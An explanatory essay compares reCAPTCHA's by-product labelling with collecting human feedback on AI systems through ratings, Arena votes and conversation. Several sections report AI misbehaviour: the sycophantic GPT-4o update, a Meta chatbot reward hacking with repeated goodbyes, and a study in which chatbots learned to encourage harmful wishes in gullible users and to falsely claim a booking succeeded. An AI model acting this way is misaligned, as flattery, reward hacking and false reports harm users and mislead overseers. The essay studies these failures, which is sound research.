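# Collecting human feedback for AI oversight as a by-product of everyday use

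## How reCAPTCHA got labels from a security check, and what AI oversight needs

reCAPTCHA is a web security service that tells human visitors apart from automated programs. In its original form, which ran from 2007 to 2018, it showed visitors two distorted words from scanned books and newspapers and asked them to type both. The service already had the spelling of one word and used it to test whether the visitor was human. Software had failed to read the other, and the visitor's typing helped to transcribe it. The visitor had come to open an email account or buy a ticket. The transcription was a by-product.

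People who build AI systems need something similar. They rely on human judgements to train those systems and to find out how they behave after public release, but paid judgements are slow and expensive. Much of what people do while using AI for their own purposes, such as correcting an answer or deleting a suggestion, already contains a judgement. Whether these judgements can help AI developers as typed words helped digitise old books depends on why reCAPTCHA worked.

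### The two-word test

A CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart") is a small task that people can do and programs cannot, such as reading warped letters. Without one, a single program can pose as many people. In *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) describe an online poll in which universities competed for votes. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and every other school got fewer than 1,000.

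The tests kept programs out, but the effort people put into them was otherwise wasted. In *Stop Spam. Read Books*, the Carnegie Mellon University page that announced reCAPTCHA in 2007, Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at the university who had worked on the early CAPTCHAs, estimated that people took at least 60 million tests a day, at about ten seconds each. That comes to over 150,000 hours of work every day.

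Von Ahn's remedy was a form of human computation, which means organising people to do small tasks that computers cannot yet do, often while those people are doing something else. Quinn and Bederson's 2011 survey, *Human Computation*, traces the modern use of the term to von Ahn's 2005 doctoral thesis. An earlier von Ahn project, the ESP Game, collected labels for pictures from pairs of players, who scored when their words matched. In a Carnegie Mellon University profile, von Ahn described the general method: "trick them into producing something useful by doing things they'd be doing anyway." The host task is what people would be doing anyway, and a by-product label is a judgement that a system records while they do it.

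*reCAPTCHA*, a 2008 paper in *Science* by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, describes the full process. Two different optical character recognition programs, which turn pictures of text into text, read the same scanned page. The system aligns their outputs and marks a word as suspicious if the programs read it differently or it isn't in an English dictionary. This sorting took almost no resources. About 96% of the suspicious words had been misread by at least one program, while 99.74% of the remaining words had been read correctly by both. The system therefore showed people only words on which their help was likely to matter.

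The system then pairs a suspicious word with a control word, distorts both, and shows them in random order. The control word is a control item, a question with a known answer that is mixed in to test whether a person's other answers can be trusted. A visitor who types it correctly gets through, and the system records their other answer as one vote for that spelling. A visitor who mistypes it gets another pair. The system can't check the suspicious word at that point, but the order doesn't reveal which word is the test, so the visitor has a reason to type both carefully.

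Each human answer counts as one vote and each program's guess as half a vote, and a spelling needs 2.5 votes to win. Suppose the printed word is "morning", and one program read it correctly while the other read "moming". If two visitors type "morning", that spelling has 2.5 votes and wins. If both programs had misread the word, "morning" would have only 2 votes, and a third visitor would have to type it too. The two programs can add at most one vote between them, so no spelling can win unless at least two people type it. When people's answers conflict, the system shows the word to more visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues found that the exact weights made little difference to accuracy, as long as a person's answer counted for more than a program's guess.

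A settled word became a control word only if the first three human answers matched one another and differed from both recognition programs' guesses. This kept the test hard for software, because both programs had misread every control word. The system then checked later users against these answers, so the supply of known answers grew with traffic. Visitors who could not read a pair of words could ask for a new one. If six visitors rejected a word before its spelling was settled, the system discarded it as unreadable.

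### What the first year produced

To measure accuracy, the team took 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, chosen at random from five years between 1860 and 1970, and compared reCAPTCHA's transcription with one by two professionals. reCAPTCHA got 216 of 24,080 words wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. A standard recognition program working alone got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professionals' transcription had 189 errors before the team corrected it, so the text produced as a by-product of logging in was about as accurate as paid professional work.

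The 99.1% figure covers every word in the articles, including the majority that software read without help, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the visitors' answers. In a typical book, the system marked about a quarter of the words as suspicious. If the newspaper articles were similar, they held about 6,000 suspicious words. Even if all 216 errors were among these words, the voting would have settled more than 96% of these words correctly. The true figure was probably higher, because the most common errors came from the recognition programs dividing lines incorrectly or skipping words, which visitors couldn't fix by typing carefully.

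Two human answers were enough for 67.87% of the suspicious words. Another 17.86% took three, 7.10% took four and 3.11% took five. The remaining 4.06% needed six or more or were discarded. Two human votes alone could not settle a word under the voting rule, so when two answers were enough, a program's guess must have matched them. In about two thirds of cases, people were therefore confirming a reading that a program had already produced. They were doing less reading from scratch than the phrase "human transcription" suggests and more choosing between machine outputs, as people do in much human feedback on AI.

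In its first year, reCAPTCHA served more than 1.2 billion challenges and transcribed over 440 million words, or about 2.7 challenges per word. Von Ahn and colleagues equate this to 17,600 books. By the summer of 2008 it was transcribing more than four million words a day, which they estimate would have taken over 1,500 people working full time with conventional double typing. Some 40,000 websites used the service by then. The number had passed 100,000 when Google bought it in September 2009, according to von Ahn and Cathcart's *Teaching computers to read* (2009). They wrote that Google would use the technology to improve its own scanning of books and newspapers.

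A thousand randomly chosen users took 13.06 seconds on average to solve a reCAPTCHA, and a different thousand took 13.51 seconds to solve an ordinary seven-letter CAPTCHA. The difference was not statistically significant, so collecting the labels did not measurably slow users down on average. But in countries where English is not the main language, users took 16.32 seconds on reCAPTCHA and 13.91 on the ordinary CAPTCHA, according to a note at the end of the paper. They also failed more often, with pass rates of 92.6% to 96.9%, compared with 97.1% to 97.4% in English-speaking countries.

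### Why it worked

Quinn and Bederson classify reCAPTCHA as "implicit work", where the computation becomes part of something people were already doing. They say examples are scarce because it is very hard to match a task to an existing activity. reCAPTCHA achieved this match only because several conditions held at once.

Websites used CAPTCHAs before reCAPTCHA existed and would have kept using them without it, so people had to do the host task anyway. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) identifies access to the content behind the test as users' main incentive. Because the test was compulsory, answers came from nearly everyone who wanted to get in, whereas a volunteer scheme would have drawn only keen people. Most users did not know they were doing valuable work, according to the university's own announcement, *Computer users are digitizing books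 quickly and accurately with Carnegie Mellon method* (2008). One user later sued Google over the unpaid typing.

The extra word in reCAPTCHA added no measurable time, at least for readers of English, because two real words took about as long to type as the string of random characters they replaced. At 13 seconds each, 1.2 billion challenges took more than four million hours, but users would have spent those hours on the older tests too. A scheme that adds a question to an existing task is at a disadvantage because it takes users extra time, even if the question is short.

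Each item was also small and had one right answer. Software could cut a single word out of a page, and a stranger could read it without the rest of the sentence. Because a printed word has one correct spelling, two strangers who independently type the same thing are very probably both right. Agreement is evidence of truth only when a question has one right answer, since a vote on a matter of taste just identifies the most popular answer.

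Ordinary people could read the words, because reading a faded word takes no training. Over more than a billion responses, visitors passed the test 96.1% of the time, even though a single typo meant failure. Nearly everyone was qualified, so the team never had to identify qualified people.

Finally, some of the answers were known. The system could test visitors as they answered only because it already had the correct answer for the control word. The same test kept programs out and screened the transcriptions for carelessness.

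All of these relied on the premise of human computation, that computers could not do the work, and this premise held only for a time. Shet (2014), reCAPTCHA's product manager at Google, reported in *Are you a robot?* that AI could now read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Google began to replace the typing with a checkbox and an analysis of the visitor's behavior. It kept puzzles for doubtful cases, including new ones that asked people to pick out pictures of cats or turkeys. Quinn and Bederson had allowed for this change when they described human computation as work that computers might someday do.

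The same thing could happen to human judgements of AI, and to some extent it has. Developers already do part of the work with AI judges, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. But while good enough software can read an old newspaper regardless of who wants it read, whether an answer gave a user what they wanted depends partly on the user, and a judge without access to the user's purpose can only infer it. By-product labels seem most likely to stay valuable for questions that depend on the user in this way.

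### How human judgements train an AI system

Oversight means judging what an AI system does in order to train, correct or stop it. The language models behind chatbots need it because developers first train them to continue text, using an enormous body of writing, which is different from training them to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong model at this early stage. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model produced the right name, then continued with text about John McCain, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009.

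People can recognize a bad answer, but nobody has managed to write down a formula for a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices instead. It starts with a model that can already follow a user's questions. Human evaluators see two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Lambert notes that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

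A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states the standard link between scores and choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$, given the request $x$. On the right, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices.

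In the last step, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these scores as the reward signal, altering the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person reads the new answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the reward model as a way to reduce direct human input and save money. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting fresh comparisons of the improved model's answers and using them to refine the reward model.

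A preference label therefore affects much more than a typed word did in reCAPTCHA, where a wrong reading spoiled one word on one page. The label influences how the reward model scores every later answer, so if many labellers share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, the finished model can end up long-winded. Collecting more labels from the same kind of people averages out their careless mistakes but doesn't reduce the shared bias. The formula is also limited because it contains only the difference between two scores. A label records that one answer beat another, and Lambert points out that the winner is often not correct in any absolute sense, since both answers may be wrong.

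reCAPTCHA asked people to read words that two programs had read differently. The original version of reinforcement learning from human feedback chose its questions in a similar way. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, it trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of outputs on which those models disagreed most. A scheme that collects labels from ordinary use has less control over what gets labeled, because users bring their own requests and most of them may concern things the model already does well.

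Everyday use is an attractive source of labels because buying them is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor, delivered over about six weeks, as one of the smaller ones, and says that professional workforces currently produce the datasets for the most popular models. Purchased labels also go stale, because labels work best on outputs from the same version of the model that is being trained (on-policy data), though in practice developers accept outputs from a closely related model. Users of a live product judge its current outputs, so their labels are close to on-policy without any special arrangement.

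Developers train models on many mathematics problems without asking for people's opinions, because a program can check the answers. They still use human preferences for qualities that no program can verify. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the kinds of text that went into the model. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind current models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

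### Watching a system in use, and the limits of human checking

Developers continue to judge an AI system's behavior after releasing it. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024), who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, describes how developers use models to monitor the traffic of a released system. One of Leike's examples of a question that needs answering is whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. This is a yes-or-no question, but there is no answer key. Leike says developers can pay people to answer such questions for now. Users can also help. Their complaints may expose failures that a monitor missed, and developers can test the monitor on confirmed complaints.

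Monitoring needs more accurate labels than transcription did, because the events that matter are rare. If one interaction in 10,000 does real harm, and a source of labels wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless interactions (about reCAPTCHA's overall error rate), a million interactions would yield at most 100 true alarms and about 9,000 false ones. That error rate is excellent for transcribing newsprint, but in monitoring it would make the harmful cases hard to find unless a further check sorted the alarms. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error, because the reward model fits the pattern across many comparisons.

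People cannot check everything AI systems do. A model can answer far more requests than any staff could read, and some of its work is hard to check. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) observe that checking quality and safety gets harder as AI takes on more challenging tasks, and that people already struggle to verify the facts in AI answers. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too hard for people to check unaided.

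Most of these methods use AI to help people evaluate work, in the hope that evaluating it stays easier than producing it. Leike calls this hope a common theme of the field. When Jain and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for fact-checking, their accuracy improved, but they relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Their trust was better placed when they saw only search results and evidence. The same team got better results by dividing the work between human and AI raters, based on the AI's confidence, than by using either alone.

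Another approach is to require less from each person. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels for tasks beyond any single expert. These labels state that a given answer is wrong without identifying the right one. A specialist who could not solve the whole problem may still be able to rule something out. The paper derives an unbiased estimate of an AI system's performance from such labels and shows how to combine many of them with a few ordinary labels. This is encouraging for by-product labels, which also tend to be partial, but the paper's labellers have relevant expertise that a passing user may lack.

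By-product labels mainly help with volume. They provide many more judgements, from people who are already looking at the output, but they don't make those people more capable of judging it. reCAPTCHA didn't need more capable judges, because its hardest words were hard only for machines.

### Four places to collect labels

Developers could collect judgements at four main points in everyday use of AI. A product can ask users to rate an answer or choose between two. Developers can also infer judgements from conversations in which users rephrase requests, correct mistakes, or express thanks or annoyance. People who write code or prose with AI keep, change or delete its suggestions, and their software can log what remains. An agent can use a permission prompt to ask for approval before it acts, and each answer is a judgement of the proposed action.

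Users knowingly give explicit feedback, such as ratings and approvals, while developers infer implicit feedback from behaviour, such as conversation and edits. Quinn and Bederson would not count implicit feedback as human computation, a term they reserve for work that the system directs. They class the study of traces that people leave for their own reasons as data mining, and their example is Google's use of links between web pages. They add that worries about motivation and cheating make no sense for data mining. That seems too simple, since people do create links to push a page up the rankings. The distinction still matters in practice, because developers who don't ask users any questions cannot include one with a known answer.

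None of the four feedback sources meets all of reCAPTCHA's conditions. Users can read an answer without rating it, so they need some other reason to rate, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Conversation takes no extra time, but it lacks a single right answer to check against, because a rephrased request might mean that the model failed or that the user had a new idea. Deleted code is similarly ambiguous, and the person who kept the rest may not have been able to judge it. Permission prompts come closest to reCAPTCHA, since the agent waits until the user responds. But they also reward users for approving as quickly as possible, and they have no equivalent of reCAPTCHA's control word to show whether the user read the request.

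## Asking users to rate and compare answers

The most direct way to learn what users think of an AI system's answers is to ask them. Chatbots do this with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let a user judge a single answer, and with side-by-side comparisons, in which the user picks the better of two answers to the same request. Developers can turn either kind of explicit feedback into a reward signal.

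### From clicks to scores

When users rate answers one at a time, developers can train a model to predict the probability that an answer will get a good rating, and use that as the answer's score. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They trained their reward model on a million replies, labeled 1 if a user had added a heart and 0 if not. The zeros include replies that people disliked, replies they thought were fine, and replies they liked but didn't react to.

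For comparisons, developers use the formula given earlier for preference labels, which is known as the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of odds, it is

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = e^{\,r_A - r_B}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Suppose users prefer answer A to answer B 75 times out of 100. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score must be $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 points, above B's. If users prefer B to a third answer, C, 60 times out of 100, that gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. A is then about 1.50 points above C, and the formula predicts that people would choose A over C 82% of the time, although nobody has compared the two.

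A reward model reaches such scores gradually, by minimizing $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over all the comparisons, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model had given the opposite result, so surprising choices change the scores most. The change is proportional to 0.18 if a user picks A over C, as predicted, and to 0.82 if the user picks C.

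Because only the gaps between scores matter, comparisons still can't show whether any of the answers is good enough.

### Arena: free models in return for votes

Comparing answers takes more effort than giving one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because the user has to read two. Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena, gets people to do it by offering free use of leading models. A visitor types a request, and the site chooses two anonymous models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists the four possible votes: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which gives curious visitors a reason to vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count toward the public ranking, which the site calculates with the Bradley–Terry model.

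This arrangement has produced a lot of data. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that described the platform, announced the release of 100,000 votes. The public log that Chen and colleagues used holds 1.8 million, collected in just under 16 months, or about 3,800 a day. Developers also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena supports itself by selling evaluations based on user feedback. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

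Like reCAPTCHA, Arena gives people something they want and gets judgements in return. reCAPTCHA could turn away a visitor who mistyped the control word, but Arena can't check votes this way because they have no known right answer. Someone who clicks at random sees the models' names just as quickly as someone who reads both answers. Organized groups could also rig the votes.

The "both are bad" button adds information that comparisons leave out, but people's standards for pressing it change. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models. For a given pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher on the same pair over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. Yet in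 2024, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People seem to have raised their standards as they got used to better AI, without changing their minds about which model was better.

A thumbs-down is also a judgment about whether an answer is good enough, so it probably drifts in the same way. If so, a developer who sees approval fall cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the model got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest having people judge some unchanged models in every period and correcting the other models' results with those votes. In their data, correcting each model's results with votes on other unchanged models cut the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

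### What a million conversations yield

People who are busy with something else rarely rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns, in only about 120 conversations. At that rate, a million conversations would yield about 32,000 ratings, from about 19,000 conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

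Other systems have had very different rates. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that users of BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot Meta put online in 2022, gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, and that 19% of conversations contained at least one rating.

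| System | Published rate | Ratings per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Thumbs on 0.6% of turns | About 32,000 |
| Meta AI (Han and colleagues) | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages | About 5,700, if conversations are as long as at Google |
| BlenderBot 3 (*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*) | Thumbs on 4.8% of the bot's messages | About 550,000 |

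BlenderBot 3's conversations were about twice as long as those at Google, which explains part of the difference. Its visitors had also come to try out a chatbot, so rating it didn't interrupt another task. The lower figures are the safer assumption for a button added to a product that people use for work. Surveys can make feedback seem more frequent than it is. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 users said they had submitted thumbs feedback, but that count could include people who had rated only one answer.

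Even the low response rates give a large product plenty of training data, but they are a serious problem for monitoring. If one conversation in 10,000 does real harm, every million conversations include 100 harmful ones. At the Google tool's response rate, users would rate only about two of those 100, unless people who had been harmed were more likely to respond.

Developers also can't assume that unrated messages are good. Independent judges found that 17.5% of BlenderBot 3's unrated messages were bad. Even if every thumbs-down was deserved, users flagged at most about 12% of all bad messages.

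### Who presses the button

People who rate answers differ from people who don't. All of BlenderBot 3's ratings came from 31% of its users. Hearts on Meta AI clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and users often gave them to say goodbye. Han and colleagues also noticed that users tended not to reward refusals, even when refusing was right.

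Differences in willingness to respond can distort the totals. If 90% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating, only 75% of the ratings will be positive. This would do little harm when comparing two versions of a model if the skew were the same for both, but a friendlier tone in one version might change who responds as well as what they think.

The skew can also change over time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They note that as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may become rarer, so other kinds of conversation would take up more of the sample. Developers can reweight ratings so that each topic counts in proportion to its share of all use, but that doesn't help if, within a topic, people who rate answers want different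 things from people who don't.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its answers were too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

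The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behavior "felt" slightly off. Some worried about its tone and style, though no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its published principles for model behavior discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

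The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

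OpenAI initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favors more agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't show that the thumbs data alone would have produced the same model.

It does show a weakness in the A/B test, which was not independent of the training. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on those ratings will learn to flatter them, and will then do well in a test that counts the same ratings. Only the expert testers raised a warning before launch, and their evidence did not come from user ratings.

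OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons to block a release even when the metrics look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it argued were often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

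### Why pleasing answers get good ratings

Experiments have since found the same preference among other groups of people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict and an AI's response to it. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. In both, participants rated the quality of answers about 9% higher when the AI took the user's side. Those who discussed their own conflict with the sycophantic AI also became more convinced that they were right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Ratings collected at the end of those conversations would therefore have favored the AI that made reconciliation less likely.

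Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk to three unlabeled AIs and choose which one they would most like to continue with. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The agreeable AI was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to cite objective advice. All three AIs had the same instructions about tone, so agreement itself seems to have made the difference.

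A more accurate model can even get lower ratings. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model. Under repeated pressure to accept wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified model and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they gave the accuracy-first version an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, and the unmodified model 4.41. This doesn't prove that people prefer wrong answers, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks. The instructions may also have made the accuracy-first version sound colder.

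People seem to want only so much flattery. Naveed and Fain found that neither of their two sycophantic versions got significantly higher ratings than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users often. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), perceived quality rose as responses went from critical to neutral or affirming, but fell once they became sycophantic. Training on people's ratings could still produce excessive flattery, even if they dislike it.

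This is partly because training can greatly exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model writes four equally good drafts, one of which agrees with the user a little more, and the reward model gives that draft an extra 0.2 points. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to winning just 55% of comparisons, but a training method that keeps the highest-scoring draft will keep the agreeable one every time. The reward model may also have seen too few extreme answers to learn that people dislike them.

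Han and colleagues, who trained their models by picking the best of four drafts, observed a similar process in a live product. They gave the heart signal a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another, and both versions used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In the first version, hearts rose by 9.7% but the helpfulness score fell by 4%. In the second, hearts rose by 28% but the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Hearts were so rare that even the larger increase was only from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages.

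Replies from both versions became more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions. They also contained more goodbyes, because people often gave hearts to friendly farewells. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. When one user typed gibberish, the more heavily trained version repeatedly replied with goodbyes. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

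In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how much worse this could get. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and some users were gullible and rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In another setting, a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

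Williams and colleagues built these users to be exploitable, so their results show what this kind of training can produce but not how often it would happen with real people. They also identify a danger specific to feedback from users. A model usually has no information about the paid workers who will grade its answers, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them. When users give the ratings, the model can use the conversation to learn a good deal about the person rating it.

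Sharma and colleagues found that real conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But selecting answers with a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses neither substantially increased nor reduced such behavior on a set of test prompts. A preference model with broader training may therefore avoid much of the bias in raw thumbs ratings, although this one did not correct the problem.

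### What to do with the ratings

The safest use of ratings is to find faults. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) gives some support to OpenAI's remark about the thumbs-down, as paid judges agreed with 79% of users' dislikes but only 70% of their likes. BlenderBot 3 also asked users who disliked a message to choose a reason from a menu, and most reported that it was nonsensical or off topic. Staff can check such complaints before anyone changes the model. A mistaken complaint then takes up a few minutes of someone's time, whereas in training it would become a mistaken reward. But users don't complain about failures they enjoy. In Sharma and colleagues' data, even conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs got more thumbs-up than average.

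Developers who do train on ratings can limit the weight they give them. At a weight of 0.1, Meta got modestly more hearts with slightly less helpfulness, and Han and colleagues saw none of the repetitive goodbyes that appeared at 0.3. But the share of messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled, so the smaller weight reduced the hacking without eliminating it. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. As in the GPT-4o case, the influence of each signal also depends on all the others, so a new signal can weaken an existing safeguard that nobody has changed.

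Delayed ratings might catch advice that feels good at first and turns out badly. Sharma and colleagues found hints of this in conversations where users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements. These conversations often contained signs of regret, and their thumbs-up rates were well below average. But a delay helps only if people discover the harm. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants kept finding the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, even though they ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They rated each conversation as soon as it ended, so the study didn't test whether they would have judged the advice differently after living with its results. Long-term signals are also harder to train on. Han and colleagues warn that outcomes such as whether a user comes back can be much harder to predict from a model's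 responses than hearts.

A separate test for sycophancy doesn't depend on what users like, but it has to cover several behaviors. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic model versions each validated users in about 94% of responses, but under pressure to accept a wrong answer, one ended up right 44.7% of the time and the other only 8.7%. A test of validation alone would have missed that difference. Standard tests can also miss behavior that a model directs at particular people. When 2% of Williams and colleagues' simulated users were exploitable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

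Adding safety data to the training improved the models' scores on such tests but removed little of the harmful behavior. Using an AI judge to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of their trips instead. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may need to inspect suspicious answers from the same kinds of conversations the model was trained on.

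## Reading feedback out of ordinary conversation

Few people rate a chatbot's answers, but many reply to them. Someone who gets a bad answer will often complain or rephrase the question, because that is the quickest way to get a better answer. Their next message works as a label for the previous answer, and it can contain more information than a thumbs-down because people often say what was wrong.

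### Five kinds of feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such labels in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations with 25 language models, mostly from people trying out models on Arena's website. One of the three read the first 300 conversations. After dropping those that were offensive or not in English, they had 223 left, and 77 of these contained a total of 101 pieces of feedback. They sort feedback into five types.

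| Type | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 |
| Rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | 37 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I said Tuesday, not Thursday" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |

Developers can learn from a correction what the answer should have contained, while "That's incorrect" only marks the answer as bad. If a user rephrases a request and gets a better answer, developers can treat that answer as preferred to the first. Requests for clarification are harder to interpret, because the user may have found a gap in the answer or may just be curious. Praise is rare, probably because, unlike a complaint, it doesn't help the user get what they came for.

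Two thirds of the million conversations ended after one answer, so they contained no user reply to search for feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to search the rest, and it extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback. When they checked the method against their own reading, only 43% of what it extracted was correct. At that rate, about 75,000 of the extracted pieces would be real feedback, still more than twice the 32,000 thumbs ratings that a million conversations would yield at the rate of Google's coding assistant.

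### How often people give it, and how well software finds it

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. WildChat contains conversations from a free ChatGPT service whose users agreed to share their logs. It is the better guide to everyday use because its users mostly brought real tasks.

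| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

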